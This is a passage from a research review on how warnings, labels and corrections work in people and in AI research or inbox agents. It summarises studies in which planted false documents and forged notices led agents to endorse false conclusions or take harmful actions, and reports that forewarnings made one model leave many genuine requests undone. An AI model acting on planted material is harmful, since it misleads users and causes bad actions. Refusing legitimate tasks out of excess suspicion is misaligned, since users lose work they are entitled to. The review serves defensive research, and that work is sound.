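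Their defence filters the search results before they reach the model. A small classifier labels each retrieved document by its stance, which on a graphics processor took only about 1.5% as long as generating the answer. The software then passes on a quota of two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, along with an instruction to avoid bias. This reduced the average distance from neutrality by 0.106 to 0.350, depending on the direction and amount of the added material. In the test across the four models, a shift of about 0.05 remained when the added documents supported the proposition. These results are for the quota and the instruction together, but as Yang and colleagues point out, an instruction cannot supply documents for the missing side, which a quota can do whenever the search has found some.

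Balanced documents still shift a model's decisions from what they would have been without any documents. Usman also tested dossiers with 20 documents on each side and five neutral ones, which moved the seven models' decisions by 0.12 to 0.48 points on average compared with no evidence. Balance prevents a selector from choosing the direction of the shift, but a model may still react to the arguments themselves or move to the middle option.

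A fixed quota is also a selection rule, and it discards information. If 45 of 50 reports support a claim, the quota still presents two for and two against, and a reader who takes them at face value won't change its belief. This loss matters little when the question is whether school uniforms are a good idea, where neutrality is a defensible goal. When the question is whether a drug works, the quota would make strong evidence look evenly split.

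A tally avoids this problem. Suppose software counts all fifty reports in the earlier example and finds 30 favourable and 20 unfavourable. If the reports are independent, the ten extra favourable ones multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the agent need not read most of them. Repeated copies of one report would have to be counted only once. A reader of selected evidence needs this tally, but only someone with access to the whole pool can provide it.

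If nobody can supply a tally, the agent can look for evidence itself. Usman recommends giving agents independent routes to evidence but did not test the idea. A fresh random sample avoids the original selection, but a small one is weak evidence. Three favourable reports out of five, the most likely result if the claim is true, multiply the odds that it is true by only 1.5. Search engine results are not a random sample, and the same advocate may have written many of the top-ranked pages. An agent with three favourable trials from a manufacturer would do better to search for the drug in a public register of clinical trials, which can list trials whose results the manufacturer never forwarded.

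## When to warn and how long a warning lasts

Most experiments on warnings test people within minutes of the warning, but misleading material may reach them weeks later, when they have forgotten much of what they learned. A language model does not forget over time as people do, though it can lose a warning partway through a task. A warning's effect also depends on whether it comes before or after the misleading material.

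### Inoculation over days and weeks

In three experiments reported in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), people played either the inoculation game *Bad News* or Tetris and then rated headlines. The effect of *Bad News* lasted at least three months when the researchers tested players at regular intervals, but it was no longer significant after two months when they left out the tests in between. Rating headlines may have served as practice, in which case studies with repeated tests overstate how long a lesson lasts for people who aren't retested. But these two experiments had only 151 and 194 participants, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

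In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five larger experiments with 11,759 people in total. They compared a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the game *Bad News*, and a short video about manipulative emotional language. After eight or nine days, some participants received a booster that repeated or reinforced the lesson. The table gives Cohen's d relative to people who were not inoculated.

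| Format | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 | not significant | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The three formats are hard to compare because the studies measured different outcomes. Readers of the text estimated how far scientists agree after seeing a misleading petition, players rated the reliability of misleading posts, and viewers tried to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. The game's effect after nine days could be due to chance. The evidence on videos is mixed, because Maertens and colleagues also report that the effect was no longer statistically significant within two weeks without a booster.

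The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less in the next three weeks. Some researchers had expected inoculation to grow stronger over the first few days, as people thought of more arguments. This result suggests otherwise, but the petition attacked the same point the text had defended, so people had little need for new arguments.

Maertens and colleagues conclude that the effect lasts mainly as long as people remember the lesson. People who remembered more did resist better, but this might be because attentive people do both. The video boosters are a stronger test, and their results only partly support the conclusion. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 with a booster that explained again how to spot manipulative language and 0.26 with one that only warned of the danger again, which was hardly more than with no booster. But showing the original video again improved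 memory at least as much as the explanatory booster did, and the effect was only 0.25.

General advice fades as well, and most of the American gain from Facebook's tips had gone within three weeks.

### Remembering a claim without its warning

People can also remember a claim and forget why they doubted it. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment with articles attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources persuaded more people at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. A discredited message can even become more persuasive with time because people stop connecting it with the reason for doubt, which psychologists call the sleeper effect.

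Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. In 1988, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues showed in 17 experiments that it occurs reliably when people note a message's main arguments, learn only afterwards that the message is suspect, and then immediately rate how trustworthy the communicator is.

Advertising labels lose influence in a similar way. In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants rated product claims that were either labeled as advertising or attributed to a trustworthy product tester. The advertising label lowered ratings considerably when they first saw the claims, but much less at a later test.

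### Before, during or after exposure

If people tend to forget a warning that follows a message, it might be better to warn them first, so that they read the message with suspicion. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) showed people 15 headlines, three of them invented. One group had to click past a notice that the next story was entirely made up. A second group saw the notice under the headline, and a third saw it only after rating the story.

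At first, the advance warning lowered the perceived accuracy of invented political stories, compared with the third group, which had not yet been warned. The drop was 1.28 points on a five-point scale when the story suited the reader's politics and 0.73 points when it did not. Two weeks later, Grady and colleagues showed the headlines again without warnings. The advance-warning group now believed the invented political stories about as much as the group warned afterwards, and slightly less than the group that saw the warning underneath the headlines. Every group had received some warning by then, so we can't tell from the experiment how much protection remained.

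*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) found a clearer advantage for late corrections. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated 18 true and 18 false headlines. Most participants saw a "true" or "false" tag before, alongside or after each headline. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

| When people saw the tag | Change in errors a week later, compared with no tags |
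|---|---|
| After the headline | −25.3% |
| Alongside it | −8.6% |
| Before it | +6.6% in one experiment, −5.7% in the other |

Brashier and colleagues think a tag that follows a guess is easier to remember because it works as feedback. These tags did better than tags shown alongside the headline, but mostly for true headlines. For false ones, the difference could be due to chance. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* likewise found that correcting people afterwards generally worked better than preparing them beforehand, though both helped.

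Brashier and colleagues measured what people remembered a week after learning that a story was false. An agent that pays an invoice a minute after reading it is in a situation more like Grady and colleagues' first session, where the advance warning worked.

A late correction also has to undo conclusions the reader has already drawn. People often keep relying on a claim after learning that it was retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) studied this with 435 people and an invented news report. The report included an accusation and then a retraction, each from either a journalist or a blogger.

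Readers who learned the source before each statement gave more weight to journalists than to bloggers, for both the accusation and the retraction. When readers learned the source only afterwards, it had no detectable effect on their final judgements. They still rated the bloggers as less credible, so they had taken in the information but did not use it in those judgements. Before they learned who had made the accusation, they treated it much as they would have treated one from a journalist.

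Brashier and colleagues' late tags probably worked because they gave readers a verdict to adopt. Hey and colleagues' late information about sources probably failed because it only helped readers decide how much weight to give a statement, and they apparently did not go back to reconsider what they had already accepted. Reliability labels and interest disclosures also leave this weighing to the reader, so they should probably come before the statements they apply to.

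### How a model loses a warning

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay the same between sessions, so a warning is present only if it is in the model's context. A month's delay makes no difference if the context stays the same, but the warning may weaken if the context changes.

As text accumulates, a warning at the start of a prompt may end up hundreds of pages away from the document it concerns. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models' behaviour can depend on where in a prompt the relevant item appears. In a long conversation, a model may also give recent requests and search results more weight than an instruction from many turns ago.

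Summaries could do more damage because they can remove the warning altogether. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes three research systems that store sources, interim findings and previous searches, then use them to write a report. An agent might read on AI Policy Watch, a site with a low reliability rating, that the maximum penalty is $8.7 million. If the agent records only "maximum penalty: $8.7 million", the model that writes the report will get the claim without the reason to doubt it. People take weeks to separate a claim from its source, but a summary can do it in one step.

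No one seems to have directly measured yet how quickly a warning about biased inputs weakens in any of these ways. The closest evidence concerns when the false material appears.

### False documents early and late in a research task

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave research agents 100 tasks and planted documents that supported a false conclusion. In one task, about simulating a chemical catalyst, the documents recommended a software feature that does not exist. They tested two open research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, and counted a failure only if the final report endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No report reached the false conclusion without planted documents, but 54.7% did when there was one. Adding up to four more raised the rate only slightly.

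To study timing, Zhu and colleagues added up to three false documents at different stages.

| When the false documents could appear | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search results | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| At the end of the last search results | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

An agent that meets a false document early still has time to find evidence against it, but one that meets it just before the final report has no searches left. Some of the gap between the second and third rows may arise simply because a document appeared in the middle stage only if it matched one of the agent's searches. That cannot explain the lower rate in the first row, because the researchers put those documents straight into the results.

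A document's position in the list of results hardly mattered. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. Shah and Ozgur had tested their false article only at the top of the results, and this finding suggests that its position did not account for most of the damage. Presentation mattered more, as documents written like academic papers succeeded in 61.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for social media posts.

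The models could recognise that the documents were misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools had all classified as misleading, including the three models that ran the agents. Those three still accepted the documents' conclusions when their task was to write a report rather than check a claim.

The researchers also compared an instruction at the start with a check at the end. They instructed the agent to treat information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it, and to qualify or omit weak claims. For the check, the same model searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report. The table shows the range across three models in DeerFlow.

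| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction at the start | 37–57% |
| Check at the end | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Intern-S1-Pro's rate of false conclusions was higher with both defences (62%) than with either alone (57% and 58%), possibly because the check searched the same collection and could find the false documents again. The measure counts only false conclusions, so it does not show whether the defences also removed sound ones. Zhu and colleagues did not report how well the opening instruction worked against documents that arrived late, when a warning given at the start of the task would have to last longest.

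### Withdrawing evidence from a model

Sometimes a warning can come only after the agent has read a document, for example when the publisher admits that it was forged. The agent should then stop relying on the document but keep any conclusion that other evidence supports. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters do this.

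In the simplest task, the models had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose the user says candidate B has priority, then withdraws that. B is still the right choice if it has the highest score. All the models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of cases where they should have switched to another candidate, but in only 46.7% of cases where they should have kept their first choice.

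People who show the continued influence effect keep relying on information after it is retracted, whereas these models often abandoned answers they should have kept. They may have taken the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. The pattern varied by task, and when the models had to track changing facts in short stories, they did somewhat worse when the answer should change (56.4%) than when it should stay the same (64.5%).

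Writing a brief reason before answering raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped less. In cases where the answer should stay the same, they improved accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in five of the models across four sets of tasks. Park and colleagues got larger gains from fine-tuning, but these carried over only partly to other kinds of task.

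A late warning could therefore make an agent abandon a correct penalty figure because one of the pages that gave it was forged, even if the text of the law gives the same figure. Software could avoid this by deleting the page and every note based on it, then having the model answer again from what is left. That is possible only if each note records its source.

### Boosters at the point of use

A booster helps people remember a lesson. A model doesn't need to remember a warning that is still in its context, but it may fail to apply the warning at the right moment, and a well-placed reminder can help.

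Zhang's experiment gives the clearest evidence, although it concerns puzzles about time travel. Agents could read records and then go back to change an event, but whatever they had read stayed true, so reading the wrong record could make the necessary change impossible. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 28%, 39% and 56% of episodes. Adding one sentence to the rules reminding them that reading can rule out some changes prevented a third to a half of these mistakes. When Zhang instead attached the same reminder to every record, the rates fell to 3%, 6% and 1%.

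In puzzles that also contained a record the models needed, they still read it in at least 95% of episodes, so they were not simply reading less. The single reminder already appeared just below the list of records, so the further gain came from repeating it or attaching it to each choice, not from moving it across a long context. None of Zhang's reminders helped an older model, GPT-4o-mini.

These puzzles contained no false or one-sided material, and the three models could work out on their own which record was harmful. A reminder that a page may be false is harder to act on, because the model may have no way to tell whether it is. But a reminder also helped with Kanaan and colleagues' false notices when it repeated the model's own credibility rating just before the request.

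For an agent, a booster could be a warning that software repeats beside each document, in each stored note, and before the model writes its answer or makes a payment. This final reminder may matter most for research agents, because they readily accepted documents that arrived just before the final report. Software could also store each source's rating or interest in a separate field, so the model cannot drop it when summarising the page.

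## When warnings cause harm

People use the word "backfire" for several different harms. Suppose an agent is looking up the maximum penalty under the Agent Accountability Act and is warned that some articles on the subject are false. It might become more convinced of the false figure, $8.7 million. It might start to doubt accurate pages, including the text of the law. If the warning consists of labels on certain sites, the agent might trust AI Policy Watch because that site has no label. Or it might refuse to pay a genuine fine. The evidence for the first harm is weak, but experiments have found the other three.

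### Stronger belief in the false claim

The idea that corrections strengthen false beliefs comes largely from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). Nyhan and Reifler gave people mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, with or without a correction. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, compared with 64% of those who read one.

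Larger studies have not reproduced this effect. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose politically divisive issues, where backfire should be most likely, but found none. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. An earlier version of the research, with 36 issues, found one backfire, on weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Poynter (2016) reports that it disappeared when the researchers worded the correction more simply.

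Some apparent backfires are probably measurement noise. Someone who has no firm opinion on whether Marmite contains meat might rate the claim 3 out of 10 today and 6 in three weeks. If they read a correction in between, the change looks like a backfire. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues checked for this in two experiments with a combined 920 people (*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, 2022). Participants rated 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart, and only some read corrections. No claim backfired more among those who read corrections than among those who did not. The claims that seemed to backfire most often were those people rated least consistently without any correction (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73). How important people found a claim, or how strongly they had believed it, made no difference.

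These experiments tested corrections given after a claim, mostly on ordinary survey-takers rather than committed conspiracy theorists. Even so, the results give developers little reason to fear that naming a false claim in a warning will make the claim more convincing.

The closest thing to this harm in language models appeared in Kanaan and colleagues' rating experiment, where full prebunking messages raised Llama-3.1-8B's average rating of machine-written narratives by 0.23 to 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. But most of the narratives that annotators audited were true, so the higher ratings may have been more accurate. In the experiment with false notices, none of the three warning messages raised any model's rate of harmful actions. Kanaan and colleagues ran each item only once per condition, which is enough to estimate averages but not to identify individual notices on which a warning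 backfired. To find such cases, a developer would first need to run the unwarned prompt several times to see how much the answers vary without a warning.

Warnings may be less reliable in training data. *Study finds LLMs persist in treating false claims as true* (Orland) describes models that were fine-tuned on documents explicitly flagging certain claims as false, and then presented those claims as true. This would matter to a developer who trains an agent on annotated misinformation, but it is little evidence of how an agent would respond to a warning in its context.

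### Distrust of accurate material

Warnings can make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two social media posts each. The posts contained fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, and a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. The table shows how each group's ratings differed from the control group's, in points on the rating scale. A dash means the difference could be due to chance.

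| Posts | US: belief in false claims | US: doubt about true claims | Poland: belief in false claims | Poland: doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check that focused on the claim itself | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | +0.16 |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | +0.10 | – | +0.16 |
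| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 | – | +0.13 |
| The same, with a note that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | +0.13 | – | +0.14 |

In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a detectable effect. According to the paper's summary, all the interventions reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones, but the results are more varied. The fact-checks reduced belief in false claims more than they raised doubts about true ones, and in the United States they widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims. Tips about bias increased doubt about true claims in the United States and Poland, with no detectable benefit. General news coverage of misinformation narrowed the gap in Poland, so people there became worse at telling true from false.

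When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared, including the doubts. An agent that acts within minutes of reading a warning does not have that week to recover.

Whether these interventions do more good than harm depends on what share of the claims people encounter are false. If a point of misplaced belief is as bad as a point of misplaced doubt, the American fact-check that focused on the speaker was worthwhile only if at least 23% of claims are false. For plain news coverage of misinformation, the threshold is 47%. Hoes and colleagues make the same argument without the numbers.

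Warnings about a specific falsehood seem to cause less doubt about factual news than general warnings do. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*, people who saw warnings about misinformation rated factual news as less credible, while people who saw fact-checks did not.

Studies disagree on whether inoculation causes general distrust. Simchon and colleagues found no such effect in their 33 experiments. A separate analysis pooled individual-level data from 30 prebunking experiments with 30,530 participants. It found that inoculation and media-literacy training made people more likely to call items false but no better at telling true items from false ones. The choice of experiments may explain the conflict, since all of Simchon and colleagues' data came from one extended research group.

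*Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) describes a project that could help settle whether interventions such as Facebook's tips improve discrimination between true and false news or only increase scepticism. The project aims to recalculate d′ and the criterion c from the raw data of many experiments. By June 2025, Pfänder and Altay had data from 13 experiments and considered the answer still unclear. It matters because people already lean towards doubt (d = 0.32 in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*), so a warning that adds general distrust worsens the more common error.

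A language model can become more distrustful after reading a message that contains no warning. When Kanaan and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B an unrelated message before the rating task, its ratings of genuine public guidance fell by 0.30 points and its ratings of the machine-written narratives fell by 0.19. Because the ratings of genuine guidance fell further, the model also became slightly worse at separating the two groups.

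### False warnings

A warning can also be wrong. In 2017, researchers showed 434 Americans a four-minute video of speeches in Congress and later a news article about the speeches. Some participants then read a notice that parts of the article were inaccurate. Finally, everyone took a memory test on the video.

When the article did contain errors, the notice raised the share of affected details that people recognised correctly from 46% to 52%. People who had read a vague article without details scored 59%, so the notice recovered about half the loss. When the article was entirely accurate, the same notice lowered recognition by 8 percentage points on one set of details and by 5 on another. It also raised the share of questions on which people said that none of the offered answers was correct from 7% to 15%. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect.

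The false notice thus lowered scores by about as much as the correct one raised them, but of three tests of the effect, only the one showing the 8-point fall was statistically significant. People who read the accurate article and then the false notice still remembered more than those who had read the vague article, so the notice did not eliminate the benefit of accurate reporting.

Someone who wants to discredit an accurate source can issue a false warning about it, as politicians do when they call unwelcome reports fake news. The article on AI Policy Watch does this in the sentence that dismisses the correct penalty. Shah and Ozgur compared agents' performance with and without the whole article, so we can't tell from their results how much that sentence contributed. An agent should treat a warning it finds on a web page as one more claim by the page's author, who may benefit if it is believed.

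### Extra trust in unlabelled material

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments on whether readers take a missing warning label as approval. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. The notices made those headlines seem less accurate and all the others seem more accurate, though the second effect was about a third as large. Of the participants asked, 21.5% thought the unlabelled headlines had been checked and verified.

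The second experiment, with 1,568 people who share political content online, used a more conspicuous label that stamped the word "FALSE" across the picture. The table shows how many headlines people would consider sharing.

| Headline | No labels in use | "FALSE" on three-quarters of false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, labelled | – | 16.1% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% |

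The labels reduced sharing of labelled false headlines by 13.7 percentage points and increased sharing of unlabelled ones by 6.4 points. If these effects stayed the same size however many headlines were labelled, labelling would reduce total sharing of false headlines only if it covered more than about a third of them. Coverage on the open web is usually far lower.

Trusting unlabelled items more is not irrational in itself. Suppose that a share q of all items is false and that fact-checkers label a share s of the false ones, never labelling a true one by mistake. The probability that an unlabelled item is true is then

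(1 − q) / (1 − qs)

In the second experiment, half the headlines were false and three-quarters of those had labels, so 80% of the unlabelled headlines were true, compared with 50% of all headlines. Participants knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, so they had good reason to trust the unlabelled ones more. But if 5% of pages are false and labels cover a tenth of those, 95.5% of the unlabelled pages are true, compared with 95% of all pages. In that case, a reader who treats a missing label as approval is making a mistake.

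Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. For a third group, they added "TRUE" stamps to three-quarters of the true headlines, so that a missing stamp clearly meant nobody had checked the headline. This group was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps at all, and the "FALSE" stamps worked as well as they did alone.

An agent could face a worse version of this problem, because a forger can use a new, unrated site. Experiments in which models choose between labelled and unlabelled products or tools don't show whether models make this mistake. When Wang labelled one of two tool descriptions "Sponsored", most of the models chose the unlabelled one more often, but with two options, choosing one less often means choosing the other more often. A proper test would have a model rate the same unlabelled pages twice, once when no page in its context has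 a label and once when some do. If it rates the unlabelled false pages higher when other pages have labels, it has drawn the same inference as the human participants.

Software can remove the ambiguity by giving every page a status, including "not checked". Pennycook and colleagues did not test that wording, but it gives the reader the same information as their remedy.

### Genuine requests left undone

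An agent that is too distrustful can leave invoices unpaid and miss registrations. In the notice experiment by Kanaan and colleagues, the forewarning reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of genuine requests the model completed from 89% to 48%.

Half the notices in the experiment were false, whereas a real inbox contains mostly genuine ones. Suppose that an agent like Gemini handles 1,000 notices, of which 10 are false. The forewarning would prevent about two harmful actions and leave about 406 genuine requests undone. More generally, let p be the share of notices that are false. For each notice, the forewarning prevents 0.22p harmful actions on average and loses 0.41(1 − p) genuine tasks. It is worthwhile only if one harmful action costs more than

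1.86 × (1 − p) / p

lost tasks. The next table gives this break-even cost for Gemini and three other models, based on their rounded results with and without the forewarning. Qwen3-14B is missing because the forewarning barely changed its behaviour.

| Model | Half of notices false | 10% false | 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.9 | 17 | 184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 7 | 81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
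| Gemma-2-27B | 0.4 | 3 | 35 |

Forewarning is hardest to justify for Gemini, even though that model ended up with the fewest harmful actions. The figures for Gemma-2-9B are the least certain because they are based on changes of only four and two percentage points.

How much harm a mistake does depends on the type of notice. Even without the forewarning, Gemini refused every false request for money or credentials, so all the harmful actions that the forewarning prevented concerned logistics. Going to the wrong room is annoying, but it is probably not 184 times worse than missing a registration.

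For Gemma-2-27B, the forewarning did reduce harmful actions on requests for money or credentials, by 28 percentage points. Suppose it also reduced completion of genuine requests of that kind by 7 points, as it did for genuine requests overall. If 1% of notices were false, the forewarning would then break even when one theft did as much harm as about 25 lost tasks. A stolen password or a fraudulent payment could easily do that much harm, so a forewarning might make sense for a payment agent that uses this model.

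Showing the warning only beside notices that a filter flags as suspicious could improve the trade-off. If the filter flagged 80% of false notices and 5% of genuine ones, then among 1,000 notices, 10 of them false, it would flag 8 false notices and about 50 genuine ones. Gemini's break-even point would fall from 184 lost tasks to about 12. This assumes that the warning affects flagged notices as it affected the notices in the experiment, though it might do more harm beside genuine notices that look suspicious. The agent might also trust the two false notices the filter missed more because they carried no warning.

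Developers can also reduce the harm from each uncompleted task. Kanaan and colleagues counted a request as completed only if the model made the correct tool call, so a model that stopped to ask the user for confirmation would have failed. But a user can answer that question in a few seconds, while a silent refusal might go unnoticed until after the deadline. Developers who add a warning could therefore tell the agent to ask when in doubt, and should count questions and refusals separately when testing it.

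## Why warnings work in people and whether models share the mechanism

Anyone who uses experiments on people to design a warning for an agent relies on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Models give biased inputs too much weight, as people do.
2. Warnings help people through some mechanism.
3. Models have that mechanism, or one that behaves like it.
4. Therefore, experiments on people predict what warnings do to models.

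Most of the doubt is about whether models share the mechanism. Two mechanisms can produce the same result in one experiment but different results when the wording, delay or task changes.

### Why models give inputs too much weight

People and models make many of the same mistakes, such as failing to account for withheld evidence, but not to the same degree. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, one false article reduced GPT-5's accuracy far more than people's. People who rate news also lean slightly towards doubt. Extra suspicion increases that bias, whereas it might correct a model that accepts too much.

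The reasons for the mistakes may differ too. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a model that already favours one answer receives another from a tool or a user. For a suggested answer v and an alternative y, their theory amounts to

final odds of v over y = (initial odds of v over y)^w × e^t

The weight w measures how much the model keeps of its initial opinion, and t measures how far the suggestion pushes v. A reader who followed Bayes' rule would have a w of 1, and the source's reliability would affect only t.

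Suppose the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a calculator reports 137. The model's initial odds are nine to one in favour of 127 over 137. If w is 1, the report must multiply the odds on 137 by more than nine to change the answer. If w is 0.4, the initial odds shrink to 2.4 to one, so multiplying the odds on 137 by more than 2.4 is enough.

Across nine models solving arithmetic problems, w ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. It was lower in every model when the suggestion came as a tool's output (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came in a user's sentence (0.30 to 0.85). Agents receive web pages through tools, so this may help explain why one page can override a model's existing knowledge. But the experiment's tools were calculators and similar programs, and a web page might influence a model less than they do.

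Models were also more easily misled by errors they already tended to make. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer in 65% of trials, but comparable wrong answers in 6%. A model has no initial answer for the penalty under the Agent Accountability Act, so it has little basis for rejecting a false figure.

### How rewards can teach a model to follow hints

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* offers a possible cause in training. Its authors had found that small language models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt described the source as no better than chance. They then tried to produce the same behaviour in a small transformer, the kind of neural network on which language models are built, in three steps:

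1. They wrote 800 artificial questions, each with four possible answers whose probabilities they knew.
2. They taught the transformer these probabilities and how to adjust them for hints from two sources. One source was right about 48% of the time, so its hints should raise the log-odds of the suggested answer by 1. The other was right 25% of the time, which is chance, so its hints should change nothing.
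3. They rewarded the transformer for choosing the suggested answer, equally for both sources, and penalised it for departing far from what it had learned.

After the third step, the transformer no longer ignored the useless source, though it still followed the better one more. This fits the theory, in which the reward can add as much as 1.67 to the log-odds of any suggested answer, whichever source suggests it. A source would deserve that much weight if it were right 64% of the time. The transformer's answers to questions without hints also drifted, although this step included no such questions.

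Developers don't deliberately reward models for following bad hints, but the paper cites evidence that training on people's preferences can reward agreement over truth. If something like this happened to language models, a warning would have to counteract a trained habit rather than correct a mistaken belief about a source. That would fit the finding that an explicit warning not to rely on a retrieved answer removed only about half of the answer's influence.

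The experiment shows that such rewards can produce the behaviour, but the researchers say it does not establish the cause in real models. They chose which training stage to analyse partly because the transformer's responses at that stage resembled those of language models, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

### Four explanations of inoculation in people

Nobody has settled how warnings protect people. McGuire's theory starts with felt threat, which motivates people to defend a belief. Compton's *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* reports that scholars have begun to question how much threat matters and, in some cases, whether it matters at all. The meta-analysis by Banas and Rains did not find that people who felt more threat resisted persuasion better, although a small amount might still be necessary.

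Maertens and colleagues tried to test threat directly with their booster video about the danger of misinformation. The video added almost nothing to people's resistance, but it also didn't make them more motivated to defend themselves (d = 0.02), so the result can't show whether greater motivation would have helped.

A second explanation is that inoculation gets people to argue back. In *Testing Mechanisms and Effects of Opposition-Targeted Inoculation and Visual Strategies*, Liu, King and Niederdeppe (2022) warned people about the sugary drink industry's arguments against limits on marketing to children and drew attention to the industry's motives. The warning made people angry and led them to argue back, which reduced the effect of an industry message they read immediately afterwards, but not after a week. Anger and arguing back may both matter, but the researchers measured these reactions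 instead of assigning them, so they can't rule out another difference between readers as the explanation.

Memory has better support as the mechanism. Maertens and colleagues found that reading an inoculation text a second time improved memory of it considerably compared with a single reading (d = 0.74), while motivation stayed the same. The link between memory and resistance held even when the test posts differed from the lesson's examples, so people were not simply recognising a claim they had seen refuted.

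Some of the benefit may come from ordinary persuasion. The text told readers how strongly climate scientists agree. People who read it and then a misleading petition raised their estimate of that agreement from 84.7% to 92.1%, while people who saw only the petition lowered theirs from 84.3% to 79.5%. A reader could get this benefit by learning one fact, without getting better at resisting arguments.

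The remaining explanation is knowledge of persuasion tactics, which the inoculation games and videos try to teach. People apply this knowledge to new posts, but in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments it improved their judgement of real headlines only when combined with a reminder about accuracy.

### What a warning can do in a model

Some of these mechanisms have a rough counterpart in a model. A refutation in the context can serve the same function as one a person remembers, and a model can write counterarguments before it answers. Its training data may also enable it to identify many persuasion tactics. However, a model has no obvious counterpart to the sense of threat that a person keeps feeling for days, because nothing from a warning normally persists outside the context.

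A warning may also work as an instruction, which has little to do with inoculation. A model trained to follow instructions can obey "do not act on unverified requests" without judging any particular request. In Kanaan and colleagues' experiment, harmful actions fell by almost half when users forwarded a notice without asking for the action directly, which suggests that obedience to users explained much of the original behaviour.

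A warning may also lead a model to treat any page as more suspect, including an accurate one, because in the text from which models learn, a notice that some pages are forged will often precede discussion of a forgery. This would produce the pattern that Kanaan and colleagues observed in several conditions, where response bias shifted much more than discernment.

Or the warning may prompt a check, such as a search for a second source. Only a check can bring in new information, but it protects the agent only if the result affects what the agent does. In the models Kanaan and colleagues tested, judgments often weren't connected to actions. The four open models' credibility ratings did not predict which false notices about schedules and other logistics they acted on. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the credibility of these notices at 1.70 out of 7 on average and still acted on 48% of them.

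Kawada and Kellis found an even larger gap with logic puzzles in which a model must set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Checking a proposed solution is easy, even though solving the puzzle can be hard. Twelve models judged invalid solutions in one task and received the same solutions as suggestions in another. Models that had rejected a solution in the first task adopted it in 93% to 100% of trials in the second. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution in the first task and adopted every one in the second.

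The two tasks took place in separate trials, so a model that adopted a solution could not see its earlier verdict. The models could also work through the conditions when checking, but when they had to give a one-word verdict on a whole solution, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. Part of the gap may therefore come from models not checking when they already had an answer.

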